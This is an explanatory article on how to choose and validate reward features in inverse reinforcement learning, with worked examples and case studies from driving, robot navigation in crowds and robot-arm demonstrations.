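# How to choose and validate the set of reward features in inverse reinforcement learning

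## What is being chosen when someone chooses reward features?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods take recorded behavior and infer a reward function that the behavior appears to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function that scores each moment, and an algorithm searches for behavior with the highest total score. IRL is useful when people can demonstrate a task but can't specify its reward. Most drivers, for example, can demonstrate a decent lane change, but almost none can write down how many seconds of delay they would accept for an extra metre of clearance. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts from this difficulty and treats the driver as someone who maximizes a weighted sum of known features. Listing those features takes a good deal of work, and someone has to do it before learning starts,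 because the algorithm fits only the weights.

### The pieces of the problem

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (in driving, the car's position, speed and surroundings), a set of actions (steer, brake, accelerate), a starting state, a reward for each state and action, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from an expert, usually a person.

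An IRL problem consists of an MDP without a reward, a set of demonstrations, and an assumption about how rewards lead to behavior. Without that assumption, no behavior would count as evidence for any reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses three common assumptions: the expert acts optimally, maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, or picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value.

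The main advantage of IRL over copying an expert's actions is that a learned reward can apply in situations the expert never encountered. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Copying might teach the robot to turn right at one particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. A reward that favors high speed limits and few stop signs still applies there. How well a reward carries over to new situations depends on its features.

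### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A reward feature is a measurable property of a state, action or trajectory that the reward may depend on. A short list for a car might be:

- speed
- closeness to the vehicle ahead
- distance from the center of the lane
- braking strength
- closeness to the nearest pedestrian

Write f(s, a) for the vector of these numbers in state s under action a, and w for a vector of weights. The linear reward is

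R(s, a) = w · f(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + w₅f₅(s, a).

For a sensible driver, the weight on speed is presumably positive and the other four are negative. Summing the features along a trajectory τ gives a vector f(τ), and the trajectory's total reward is w · f(τ). A policy's feature expectation is the average of f(τ) over the trajectories it produces. (Many papers discount later steps, which changes nothing essential.) Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected reward is the dot product of w and its feature expectation, so it depends on the policy only through five averages, however complicated the driving.

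Gammelli and colleagues show that if two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε of each other, their expected rewards differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length one or less. An imitator that closely matches the expert's feature expectations can therefore do about as well as the expert without learning the expert's weights, and Abbeel and Ng relied on this fact. The guarantee holds only if the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the expert also cares about cyclists and no feature measures them, the guarantee does not cover that part of the reward.

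### The maximum-entropy model

Matching feature expectations leaves a lot open. Many policies share the same averages, and many weights make the same policy optimal. The weight vector w = 0 makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any data at all. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what became the standard way out. Among all probability distributions over trajectories whose average features equal the demonstrators', take the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that adds no preference beyond the match. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

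P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. When outcomes are random, the formula gains a factor for the probability of the transitions. Ziebart and colleagues offered that version as an approximation for cases where the randomness has little effect on behavior.

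Fitting the model means choosing the w that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. For one demonstration the log-likelihood is

log P(τ | w) = w · f(τ) − log Z(w).

The derivative of the first term with respect to w is f(τ). The derivative of log Z(w) is the sum of f(τ′) exp(w · f(τ′)) / Z(w) over all trajectories τ′. Each exponential divided by Z(w) is just P(τ′ | w), so this sum is the model's own feature expectation. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

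gradient = demonstrators' feature expectation − model's feature expectation.

If the demonstrators brake less than the model's trajectories do, the weight on braking goes down. At the best weights, the model's average for each feature matches the demonstrators' average. In deterministic environments, any local optimum of this fit is also a global one. The demonstrations affect the fit only through their feature averages, which matters a great deal for the choice of features. Two sets of recordings from the same environment with the same averages yield the same weights, even if the people drove differently in ways that no feature measures.

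In an invented example with two features, a driver can take a main road (12 minutes, one left turn) or side streets (10 minutes, three left turns), and takes the main road on three trips out of four. With both weights at zero, the model splits the trips evenly, for an average of 11 minutes and 2 turns. The driver's averages are 11.5 minutes and 1.5 turns, so the gradient is +0.5 for minutes and −0.5 for turns. Gradient ascent from zero ends at about +0.27 per minute and −0.27 per turn, which reproduces the three-to-one split exactly. The positive weight on minutes implies that the driver prefers longer trips. Weights of −0.10 per minute and −0.65 per turn reproduce the split equally well and are far more believable, because they imply that the driver dislikes both travel time and left turns.

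### What makes a reward class larger

The reward class is the set of all reward functions that a given feature list and functional form can express. The obvious way to enlarge it is to add a feature. If closeness to cyclists becomes a sixth feature, the class still contains every old reward, because the sixth weight can be zero, and it gains many new ones.

Adding products of features also enlarges the class. In the linear reward above, each feature contributes independently of the others, so an extra 10 km/h is worth the same beside a pedestrian as on an empty road, and hardly anyone drives that way. A new feature, speed multiplied by closeness to the nearest pedestrian, lets the value of speed depend on how close that pedestrian is. Adding every pairwise product and square of the five original features increases the number of weights from five to twenty.

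A neural network over the same features can represent an even wider range of rewards. *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning* (You, Lu and colleagues) applies maximum-entropy IRL to highway traffic with rewards that can take any nonlinear form. Other methods fall in between. One, described on the project page for *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, builds additional features by training classifiers on the existing ones.

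The choice of features still matters when the reward is a large neural network, as long as the network's inputs are those features. Any function of the five numbers gives the same reward to two situations where those numbers match, even if the traffic light is red in one and green in the other. A flexible network can find new ways to combine the measurements on the list, but it can't add one that the list's author left out.

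The same limit applies to the reward that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi data. Their 22 features counted a route's miles on each kind of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and its turns of each kind. The recordings covered all times of day, but no feature measured the time or the traffic, so that reward class can't represent the preference of a driver who avoids a bridge only at rush hour.

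### Why behavior never settles the reward

Even with a perfect feature list and unlimited demonstrations, behavior does not uniquely determine the reward. Every environment has infinitely many behaviorally equivalent rewards, meaning different rewards that produce the same behavior in that environment.

Scale is the simplest case. For an expert who always acts optimally, doubling every reward changes nothing, since the best route stays the best. The maximum-entropy model in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) has an explicit entropy weight β, which sets how random the behavior is. Multiplying the reward and β by the same number also leaves the behavior unchanged. With β fixed, as in the formula above, scale matters. Doubling the weights in the two-route example turns odds of three to one into nine to one. The size of the weights then measures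 how consistent the driver is, and an analyst cannot tell strong preferences from steady habits.

Potential shaping adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). For example, if Φ is minus the distance to the office, shaping adds a bonus for every metre of progress toward the office. Every route from home to work earns the same total bonus, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. With a discount factor γ, the added term is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), and the same argument works. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved that any change other than shaping, a positive linear transformation, or a combination of the two can alter which policy is best, unless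 one assumes more about the MDP. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shaping combined with positive scaling corresponds exactly to multiplying every trajectory's total reward by a positive number and adding a constant.

Demonstrations also don't determine the reward in states that nobody visits, such as driving on tram tracks when the data come from a city without trams. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two rewards give proportional totals on every possible trajectory exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping that starts from zero, and arbitrary changes on transitions that cannot occur. In principle, the maximum-entropy model reduces this uncertainty because it gives every possible trajectory some probability, so endless data would eventually include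 all of them. But real data sets are finite, and a near-collision that the model expects once in a million trips will almost certainly not appear in a data set of a thousand trips.

More data of the same kind does not help with scale or shaping. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expert's unknown policy from demonstrations, and they also write down every reward compatible with the true policy π. Up to notation, these are

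R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + γ E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(s),

with λ as the entropy weight, E as the average over next states, and one such reward for each choice of Φ. Even a perfect estimate of π would leave all of them standing, so picking one takes an extra criterion from outside the data.

Some of the literature defines equivalence more strictly, as identical behavior in every environment, which leaves far less ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the remaining ambiguity, from scaling the reward or adding a constant to every state, as trivial because it concerns only units and background reward. But the constant is harmless only when all trajectories have the same length or never end. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which steered their routes away from strings of short roads.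 *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies an unknown reward that is added to a different known reward in each task. In that setting only the constant remains undetermined, and knowing the reward up to that constant is enough to generalize perfectly to new tasks. So most of the ambiguity comes from watching an expert in only one environment, as is usual.

This is a problem because, as Lazzati and Metelli stress, equivalent rewards stop being equivalent when the environment changes. In a town where the two routes take 10 and 20 minutes and have equal numbers of turns, a driver with the first set of weights from the route example would take the longer route on 94% of trips, and a driver with the second set on 27%. The original recordings can't distinguish the two sets. Minutes and turns added up to 13 on both of the old routes, so raising both weights by the same amount raised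 both totals equally.

### The work that the feature list does

In practice, the feature list rules out many of the rewards that demonstrations cannot distinguish. The road network around Pittsburgh that Ziebart and colleagues modeled has over 300,000 road segments. A reward with a separate parameter for each segment would be severely underdetermined, and it would have no basis for scoring a street that no taxi had used. They used 22 feature weights instead, which assumes that two segments with the same features are worth the same to a driver, including segments absent from the data. The feature list also excludes most shaping terms, because few functions of the form Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) are weighted sums of 22 road counts. Expanding the class of rewards allows more of these terms.

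That assertion is a claim about what drivers care about, and the engineer makes it before seeing how well the features fit. It may be wrong because the list has a missing feature, which the demonstrator cares about but the reward class cannot express, or a surplus feature, which is in the class but the demonstrator does not care about.

People use four tests to check the choice of features. Held-out likelihood is the probability that the fitted model assigns to demonstrations it did not learn from. Feature matching on new tasks compares the feature expectation of a policy trained on the learned reward with the demonstrator's, on tasks outside the training data. Bayesian evidence is the probability of the demonstrations under a reward class, averaged over the prior on its weights. A transfer test fixes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it in a changed environment, and scores that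 policy.

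## What goes wrong with too few features, and what with too many?

When a feature is missing, the weights on the remaining features shift to compensate, and they stay wrong however much data there is. A surplus feature still leaves the right weights in the reward class, but many other weights may fit the demonstrations just as well.

### A missing feature in the two-route example

Suppose a person steers a delivery robot through a station. The short route passes a crowd, and a detour avoids it. On half of the trips the detour is 10 m longer than the short route, and on the other half it is 30 m longer. The person's reward is −1 for every 10 m of detour and −2 for passing the crowd. So the short route is always worth −2, while the detour is worth −1 or −3. With two options, the maximum-entropy model becomes

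P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)),

where D is the detour's reward minus the short route's. D is +1 for the 10 m detour and −1 for the 30 m detour, so the person takes them on 73% and 27% of trips.

Now suppose the engineer includes length as a feature but leaves out the crowd. D becomes w × 1 or w × 3, with length in tens of metres. The best w makes the model's average detour length match the person's, which is (0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3) / 2 ≈ 0.77, or 7.7 m per trip. A weight of zero gives 10 m, and the true weight of −1 gives 2.1 m. The averages match at w ≈ −0.19, about a fifth of the true size.

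| Detour | Person takes it | Length-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 73% | 45% |
| 30 m | 27% | 36% |

The person accepts far more detours than someone who cared only about walking less, so the model can fit these choices only by giving length almost no weight. On held-out trips, its average log-likelihood is −0.67 nats per choice, compared with −0.58 for the true reward and −0.69 for a coin flip.

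More data does not help. The standard error of w falls from about 0.09 with 100 trips to about 0.009 with 10,000, but the estimates center on −0.19 in both cases. A robot that maximizes this reward always takes the shortest route, even when it goes straight through a crowd that 10 extra metres would avoid.

### Unrelated features still matter

In this example the crowd always stands on the short route, so crowding and length are correlated. But in the maximum-entropy model, unlike in linear regression, leaving out a feature can distort the weights of the listed features even if it is unrelated to them. If the crowd is equally likely to stand on the short route or the detour, fitting length alone still gives a weight of about −0.58 instead of −1.

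Leaving crowds out of the feature list makes the person's choices look more random, which the model can express only through smaller weights. The same effect occurs in logistic regression, which uses the same formula. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) examines it in medical trials. The estimated treatment effect is biased even with unlimited data, even though randomization guarantees that the treatment is unrelated to everything else about the patient. According to *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), omitted predictors also shrink the remaining coefficients in models with more than two options, except under special conditions.

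If all the weights shrank by the same factor, a robot that takes the best route would choose the same route, but predictions of how people behave would be less accurate.

### How much a hidden feature can cost

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) bounds how much true reward a learner can lose when it can't observe some features. The paper scales the true weight vector to length one and defines the teaching risk as the length of the part that lies in directions the learner can't observe. In the station example, the true weights are −1 and −2 and the learner sees only the first feature, so the teaching risk is 2/√5, or about 0.89 out of a possible 1. If the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly on the visible features, its loss in true reward is at most the teaching risk times the distance between the learner's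 and the demonstrator's full feature expectations, hidden features included.

That distance can be large. The person passes the crowd on 50% of trips, but a policy with exactly the same average detour, 7.7 m, may pass it on as few as 41% or as many as 74%, depending on which detours it takes. A learner that measures only detour length can't distinguish between these policies. Haug and colleagues give a more extreme example, with five cells in a row worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can detect only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The expert goes to the right end and stays there. A policy that goes to the left end instead has the same visible features as the expert but gets the worst possible result.

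They also prove, under a smoothness condition, that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, so a perfect demonstrator appears to make mistakes. Similarly, in the station example, the best policy takes the 10 m detour but not the 30 m one, and no nonzero weight on length makes that policy optimal. A weight of zero does, but only because it makes all routes equally good.

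In grid-world simulations, learners with a low teaching risk performed more consistently, but many with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound is often pessimistic. An engineer also cannot check the bound in practice, because calculating the teaching risk requires knowing the true reward weights.

### Surplus features and undetermined weights

Go back to the station and suppose the engineer lists both length and the crowd, plus a third feature, passing a food stall. The person doesn't care about the stall, but the crowd always gathers around it, so the two features have the same value on every route. The short route's reward is then

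w(crowd) + w(stall),

and only this sum affects any prediction. The data put the sum at −2. They fit −2 and 0, 0 and −2, or +5 and −7 equally well, and no number of further trips in this station will change that.

In general, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model, so the likelihood curves sharply in directions where the features vary a lot between plausible trajectories and is flat in any direction where they don't vary. Features in real recordings often nearly coincide, but rarely do so exactly. Suppose that on 20 trips out of 1,000 the stall is open but has no crowd. The standard error of the sum of the two weights is then about 0.16, but that of the stall's weight is about 0.65, because nearly all the information about the stall comes from those 20 trips. The fit may assign much of the crowd's weight to the stall, which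 does little harm until the robot works in a station where the stall and the crowd no longer coincide.

A surplus feature can cause trouble even when it isn't closely correlated with another feature, because in a small data set almost any feature correlates a little with the choices by chance and picks up some weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a robot arm that carries a cup or a utensil past people and objects. The reward had four features that mattered and four that didn't, such as the distance to an apple. The robot started from ten demonstrations, then asked a simulated person to choose between pairs of trajectories. Pulling the weights of the irrelevant features toward zero beforehand improved the learned reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) similarly has a language model mark the irrelevant parts of the state and trains the reward to ignore them.

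### Features that the demonstrator neglected

The larger gain in that simulation came from features that did matter but that the demonstrations had taught badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, analyze this problem by giving each feature its own attention level βᵢ:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁(τ) + β₂w₂f₂(τ) + …).

If someone concentrates on keeping a cup upright and forgets about the laptop, β for the laptop is near zero, and every value of the laptop's weight gives nearly the same likelihood. The recordings look just like those of a person who doesn't care about laptops. Pruning a feature list by deleting features with small weights may therefore remove a feature that the person cares about but demonstrated badly.

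Their robot looks for features whose values vary widely across demonstrations. It compares this variation with that of simulated policies that optimize the feature and of simulated policies that ignore it. A language model screens out features that seem irrelevant to the task, and the robot then names the remaining suspicious ones and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations made after such a request raised the score of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test trajectories. Extra demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. Both changes are small, but the difference between them was statistically significant. The participants knew all four objectives from the start, so the problem with their earlier demonstrations was inattention rather than ignorance.

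All of this assumes that the feature is on the list. A robot can't ask about a feature it doesn't have.

### Noticing that no reward fits

It may still be able to tell that something is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot that estimates how well any reward in its class explains what a person does. They split the weight vector into a direction w, always of length one, and a size β, which they call situational confidence. In reward notation the model is

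P(τ | w, β) = exp(β w · f(τ)) / Z(w, β).

After each demonstration τ, the robot updates its joint belief about w and β by Bayes' rule, using P(τ | w, β) as the likelihood. Bobu and colleagues used a grid of 19 directions for w and nine confidence levels β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated Z with 1,500 sampled trajectories. If some direction explains the demonstration well, the belief concentrates on that direction at a high β. If none does, the belief shifts to low β for every direction. At β = 0, all directions predict the same random behavior, so the demonstration carries no information about w and the robot keeps its earlier belief about w.

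The station shows the same drop. The size of the fitted weights falls from √5, about 2.2, with both features to 0.19 with length alone. These numbers depend on the units of the features, and Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold for "low" on simulated trajectories.

In the test with demonstrations, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

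- When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. Two people came too close to the laptop, which lowered the confidence for the whole set.
- When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which no feature measured, confidence was low for every direction.
- With a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. From one of these the robot concluded, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop.
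- When the task was to keep the cup near the table, people lowered it gradually. The feature added up the distance at every moment, so the ideal path dropped the cup at once. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, though all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

The second experiment used corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the features by the same amount:

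β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient, and β̂ is high. Someone who wants to tilt the cup upright also moves it a little closer to the table by accident. As a way of lowering the cup that push is wasteful, so β̂ is low. From β̂ the robot estimates the probability p that its features explain the push, and it changes the weights by

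step size × p × (features after the push − features before).

Standard methods set p to 1 and learn from every push. In recordings from 12 other people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's feature set included the feature the person was correcting (p-value = 0.0017).

In the final study, another 12 people corrected the arm with both methods. When the relevant feature was missing, the cautious method ended closer to the desired trajectory, as measured by its features (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the difference was negligible (p = 0.9991), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small disadvantage. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the cautious method. Neither method learned the missing feature, but the cautious one kept the robot from ruining its other weights.

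### A missing feature or a noisy person?

Low confidence may come from a bad feature list or a bad model of how people choose, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. They also acknowledge that a missing feature can look like slight noise. This risk grows with the flexibility of the reward class, since a flexible class usually contains some reward that fits any single demonstration. They recommend collecting more demonstrations, and more varied ones, until no single wrong reward can explain them all.

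The station example suggests how many trips that might take. If the crowd always stands on the short route, the person takes the detour on 73% of trips but the length-only model predicts 45%, and a few dozen trips are enough to reveal the error. If the crowd's position is random, the person takes the two detours on 39% and 14% of trips, and the length-only model predicts 36% and 15%. Someone who cares only about length and chooses carelessly would behave almost identically, so telling the two apart would take well over a thousand trips.

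Belomestny and colleagues describe a different check, which doesn't count ordinary randomness against the features. In an appendix, they search the rewards compatible with the demonstrator's estimated policy for the one closest to a weighted sum of chosen features:

residual = minimum over Φ and w of E[(R_Φ(s, a) − w · f(s, a))²].

Here R_Φ is the compatible reward with shaping function Φ, and E averages over the demonstrator's states and actions. The residual is interpreted as the part of the reward that the features cannot capture.

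For the station with a fixed crowd, an empty feature list leaves a residual of 0.197. Adding length reduces it only to 0.157, and adding the crowd reduces it to zero. If the person cared only about length but chose carelessly, length alone would leave no residual, so here the check distinguishes noise from a missing feature.

In practice, errors in the estimated policy add to the residual, and Belomestny and colleagues give no threshold for how large a residual is too large. Listing the stall instead of the crowd would also bring the residual to zero. The check also depends on what the recordings contain. If the crowd moves at random and nobody records where it is, a list containing only length leaves about 1% of the original residual, so it looks nearly complete.

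## How do engineers in driving, navigation and robotics arrive at a feature set?

Mostly by trial and error. An engineer usually works through these steps, often more than once:

1. List the properties that seem relevant, from knowledge of the task and from earlier papers.
2. Write a formula for each property.
3. Record demonstrations and fit the weights.
4. Have a planner maximize the fitted reward, and watch what it does.
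5. If the behavior looks wrong, add, drop or redefine a feature and fit again.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014) complained that researchers typically chose features ad hoc, without systematically evaluating the alternatives. In *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) still described writing a good feature function as slow trial and error, especially for complicated aspects of a task.

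### Tuning a driving planner

Many driving planners maximize a reward whose weights an expert has tuned by hand. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) replaced that tuning with maximum-entropy IRL on a prototype car at Volkswagen. The reward is a weighted sum of 12 features. Seven describe how the car moves, including its acceleration, jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) and the difference between its speed and a target speed. Others measure closeness to the lane center and to curbs, or mark places where the car may have to stop, such as zebra crossings. One feature penalizes creeping (rolling forward very slowly where a full stop would be better), and seems to have been added after someone saw a planner do this.

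Rosbach and colleagues recorded only static surroundings and switched off object recognition. They call their 12 features base features and later tune more abstract features relative to them, much as an expert would by hand. The planner generates about 4,000 candidate trajectories in every planning cycle. The candidates closest to the human driver's behavior serve as demonstrations, and the sum Z(w) runs over the candidates instead of all possible trajectories.

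On separate test roads, learning brought the planner's best trajectory closer to the human's. The mean distance between them was 73% lower than with random weights on straight roads and 43% lower on curvy ones. Compared with the expert's weights, it was 22% and 4% lower. The comparison with the expert's weights is more informative, since almost any sensible weights beat random ones. All these comparisons use the same 12 features, so they are evidence that the learned weights are better, but they don't test the choice of features. The roads were new, but the task was the same and there was still no traffic.

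Rosbach and colleagues also used separate weights for straight and curvy roads, which they present as a strength because it lets a linear reward cover more situations. It may also be a sign that the feature list is incomplete. If the 12 features captured everything the driver cared about, in the right form, one set of weights ought to work on both kinds of road. In a later doctoral thesis, Rosbach used a neural network to predict a different reward function for each situation.

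### Adding one feature: courtesy on the highway

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) fitted the same data with and without one extra feature, a comparison that Rosbach and colleagues did not run. They suspected that human drivers care about the inconvenience they cause to others, while typical driving rewards cover only the car's own safety, comfort and progress.

They worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped, and defined the new feature as

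courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in an alternative world).

Because of the maximum, a car is penalized for making the other driver worse off but not rewarded for making that driver better off. Adding a courtesy feature also requires choosing the alternative world to compare against, and that choice can change what the car does. Sun and colleagues considered three alternatives: one where the car is absent, one where it does everything it can to help, and one where it carries on as before. In a simulated intersection, a human wants to turn right while an automated car approaches from the left. With either of the first two alternatives, the car slows down and lets the human go first. With the third, the car goes first, because a human facing a car that keeps its speed would have had to slow down anyway.

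For the comparison with real drivers, Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a public data set of traffic filmed from roadside buildings. They fitted the weights on 100 lane changes and kept the other 53 for testing.

| Feature (as a cost) | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| exp(distance to target lane / lane width) | 1 | 1 |
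| (speed − speed limit)² | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Sum of exp(−distance) over nearby cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | none | 98,900 |

The weights are relative to the target-lane feature, and the units differ, so only comparisons along a row make sense. Adding courtesy cut the weight on speed by a factor of about 100 and raised the weight on jerk by a slightly larger factor. Shifts like these would be expected if courtesy had been a missing feature and the others had been compensating for it. But they could also occur if the 100 lane changes don't determine the weights precisely, and without standard errors it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

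The larger reward class also fitted the training data better, as larger classes do, and Sun and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check. For the main test, they used each reward to plan a trajectory for each of 53 other lane changes. The courteous trajectories were closer to the human ones on average, and they left a safer gap for the driver behind. This is decent evidence that courtesy belongs in a model of these lane changes, though the test used the same road and maneuver as the training data, presumably with new drivers.

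Step 4, watching the planner, revealed behavior that would be hard to predict from a table of weights. In one simulation, the automated car has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction while a human driver approaches in that lane and another car waits behind. If the weight on courtesy is high enough, the automated car first backs up to block the car behind it, so that the human can pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues admit that this may not be practical on real roads. They also warn that a reward that explains human drivers well may not be the one an automated car should maximize.

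Later, Naumann and colleagues (2020) compared how well different cost functions explain human driving, and Huang and colleagues used naturalistic recordings to model individual drivers.

### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Different places may call for different features. Noonan, Gershon and colleagues at MIT (2025) used IRL to estimate what drivers and pedestrians care about when they meet on real roads, in *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*. At designated crossings, such as zebra crossings, the important features included pauses by the pedestrian, changes in acceleration and time gaps. When people crossed elsewhere, distances mattered, as did whether the driver and pedestrian looked at each other.

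An engineer who developed a feature list at zebra crossings might therefore drop gaze as unimportant and then lack it on a street where it matters. An engineer who has data only on the positions of cars and people can't include gaze. The available sensors often determine much of the feature list before anyone thinks about preferences.

*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, leaves even more to the designer. It splits the driving reward by hand into the car's own progress and its effect on neighboring vehicles. The second part resembles the courtesy term, but Sun and colleagues learned that term's weight from drivers, while Koev lets the designer choose the balance because driving data mix people with different styles. When calm and aggressive drivers are equally common in the data, a single learned reward may settle on either style arbitrarily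 or switch between them during training. When a minority of the recordings show hostile driving, the learned reward partly reflects it and the car collides more often.

Koev's method steered the learned behavior toward the chosen balance in two grid worlds and a simulated intersection. The demonstrations came from artificial drivers, so the results can't show whether these two components are enough to describe real drivers. Koev lists the hand-made split as a limitation of the thesis.

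### Comparing feature sets for robots in crowds

Vasquez and colleagues, who criticized ad hoc features, wrote software for swapping feature sets and learning algorithms. They used it to compare several feature sets and two IRL algorithms in large-scale simulations of a robot moving through a crowd, and scored the results on objective and subjective measures. The weakness of such a comparison is that simulated pedestrians follow rules a programmer wrote, so a feature set may do well because it resembles those rules.

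In *Analyzing the relevance of features for a social navigation task*, Ramon-Vigo, Perez-Higueras and colleagues used real people instead. A hidden operator drove a telepresence robot past two people to reach a third, and then back. The operator sometimes made the robot misbehave on purpose. An observer who believed the robot was driving itself pressed a key whenever it behaved badly. Four observers judged 12 runs each. Ramon-Vigo and colleagues then trained a classifier to reproduce these judgments from different sets of features. The features were the closest person's distance, relative velocity, relative orientation and the angle at which the person stood, along with the robot's own forward and turning speeds.

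The table gives the percentage of correct labels for bad and good behavior, with the bystanders in one fixed arrangement.

| Features | Approaching the person (bad / good) | Leaving the person (bad / good) |
|---|---|---|
| All four about the closest person | 93 / 90 | 67 / 87 |
| Without the angle | 84 / 94 | 90 / 62 |
| Without relative orientation | 76 / 79 | 67 / 80 |
| All four plus the robot's speeds | 93 / 97 | 94 / 93 |

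Adding the robot's own speeds helped most when the robot was leaving, while removing relative orientation hurt more when it was approaching. A single classifier for both directions and every arrangement of people got only 46% and 19% correct on the four features. Ramon-Vigo and colleagues concluded that a robot has to measure distances and speeds and also recognize the social situation, which none of their six features captures.

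These figures are probably too optimistic. The training and test sets were random splits of one-second averages from the same four sessions, so nearly identical moments could easily appear in both. The method is also ordinary classification, not IRL. It measures whether features separate moves that people like from moves they dislike, which helps in drawing up a feature list, but nobody optimized a reward over those features to see where the robot would go.

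Social navigation now has a fairly standard feature set. *Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2018) gives a five-feature example. Three features are bell-shaped functions centered in front of, behind and beside each person, and the other two are the distances to the goal and to the nearest obstacle. The paper compares a neural network, whose input is an image of the raw laser readings and the people's positions, with two IRL methods that use these five features.

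### A feature for collisions that have not happened yet

Distance alone doesn't show whether two pedestrians are about to collide. Two friends walking side by side are close together but in no danger, while two strangers ten metres apart may be about to collide. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* (Gonon and Billard, 2023) therefore adds a feature based on τ, the time until two people would collide if neither changed course. The feature is zero for the two friends and otherwise grows roughly as 1/τ², so a collision one second away counts about 16 times as much as one four seconds away.

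Gonon and Billard adapted one of their four features from an earlier empirical study of crowds. The original formula drops abruptly to zero as soon as two people turn enough to miss each other, so they smoothed it because their IRL method needs smooth features. The other three features are effort (acceleration), deviation from a person's desired velocity, and a bell-shaped function of the distance between people. One cost function covers everyone in the scene, so the model plans for the whole crowd at once.

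The training set had 22 samples of 4.8 seconds from a shopping mall, and the test set had 21 more from the same mall. Training and test samples were deliberately alternated in time so that both had similar crowds, so the mall test only checks performance on similar data. The optimizer also started from the true trajectories in that test, which gave it a considerable advantage.

The second test used 99 samples from a university campus, with new people and a new location, and the optimizer did not start from the correct solution. Gonon and Billard fitted two versions of the model, which penalize acceleration in slightly different ways. Both predicted positions better than a baseline that assumes everyone walks at constant velocity, and for the first four seconds they also beat an earlier IRL method. If any approach within 0.4 m counts as a collision, the baseline produced 38, the two versions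 produced four and none, and the real pedestrians had two. But the models had information about the future, because Gonon and Billard inferred each person's goal from the later half of that person's recorded walk.

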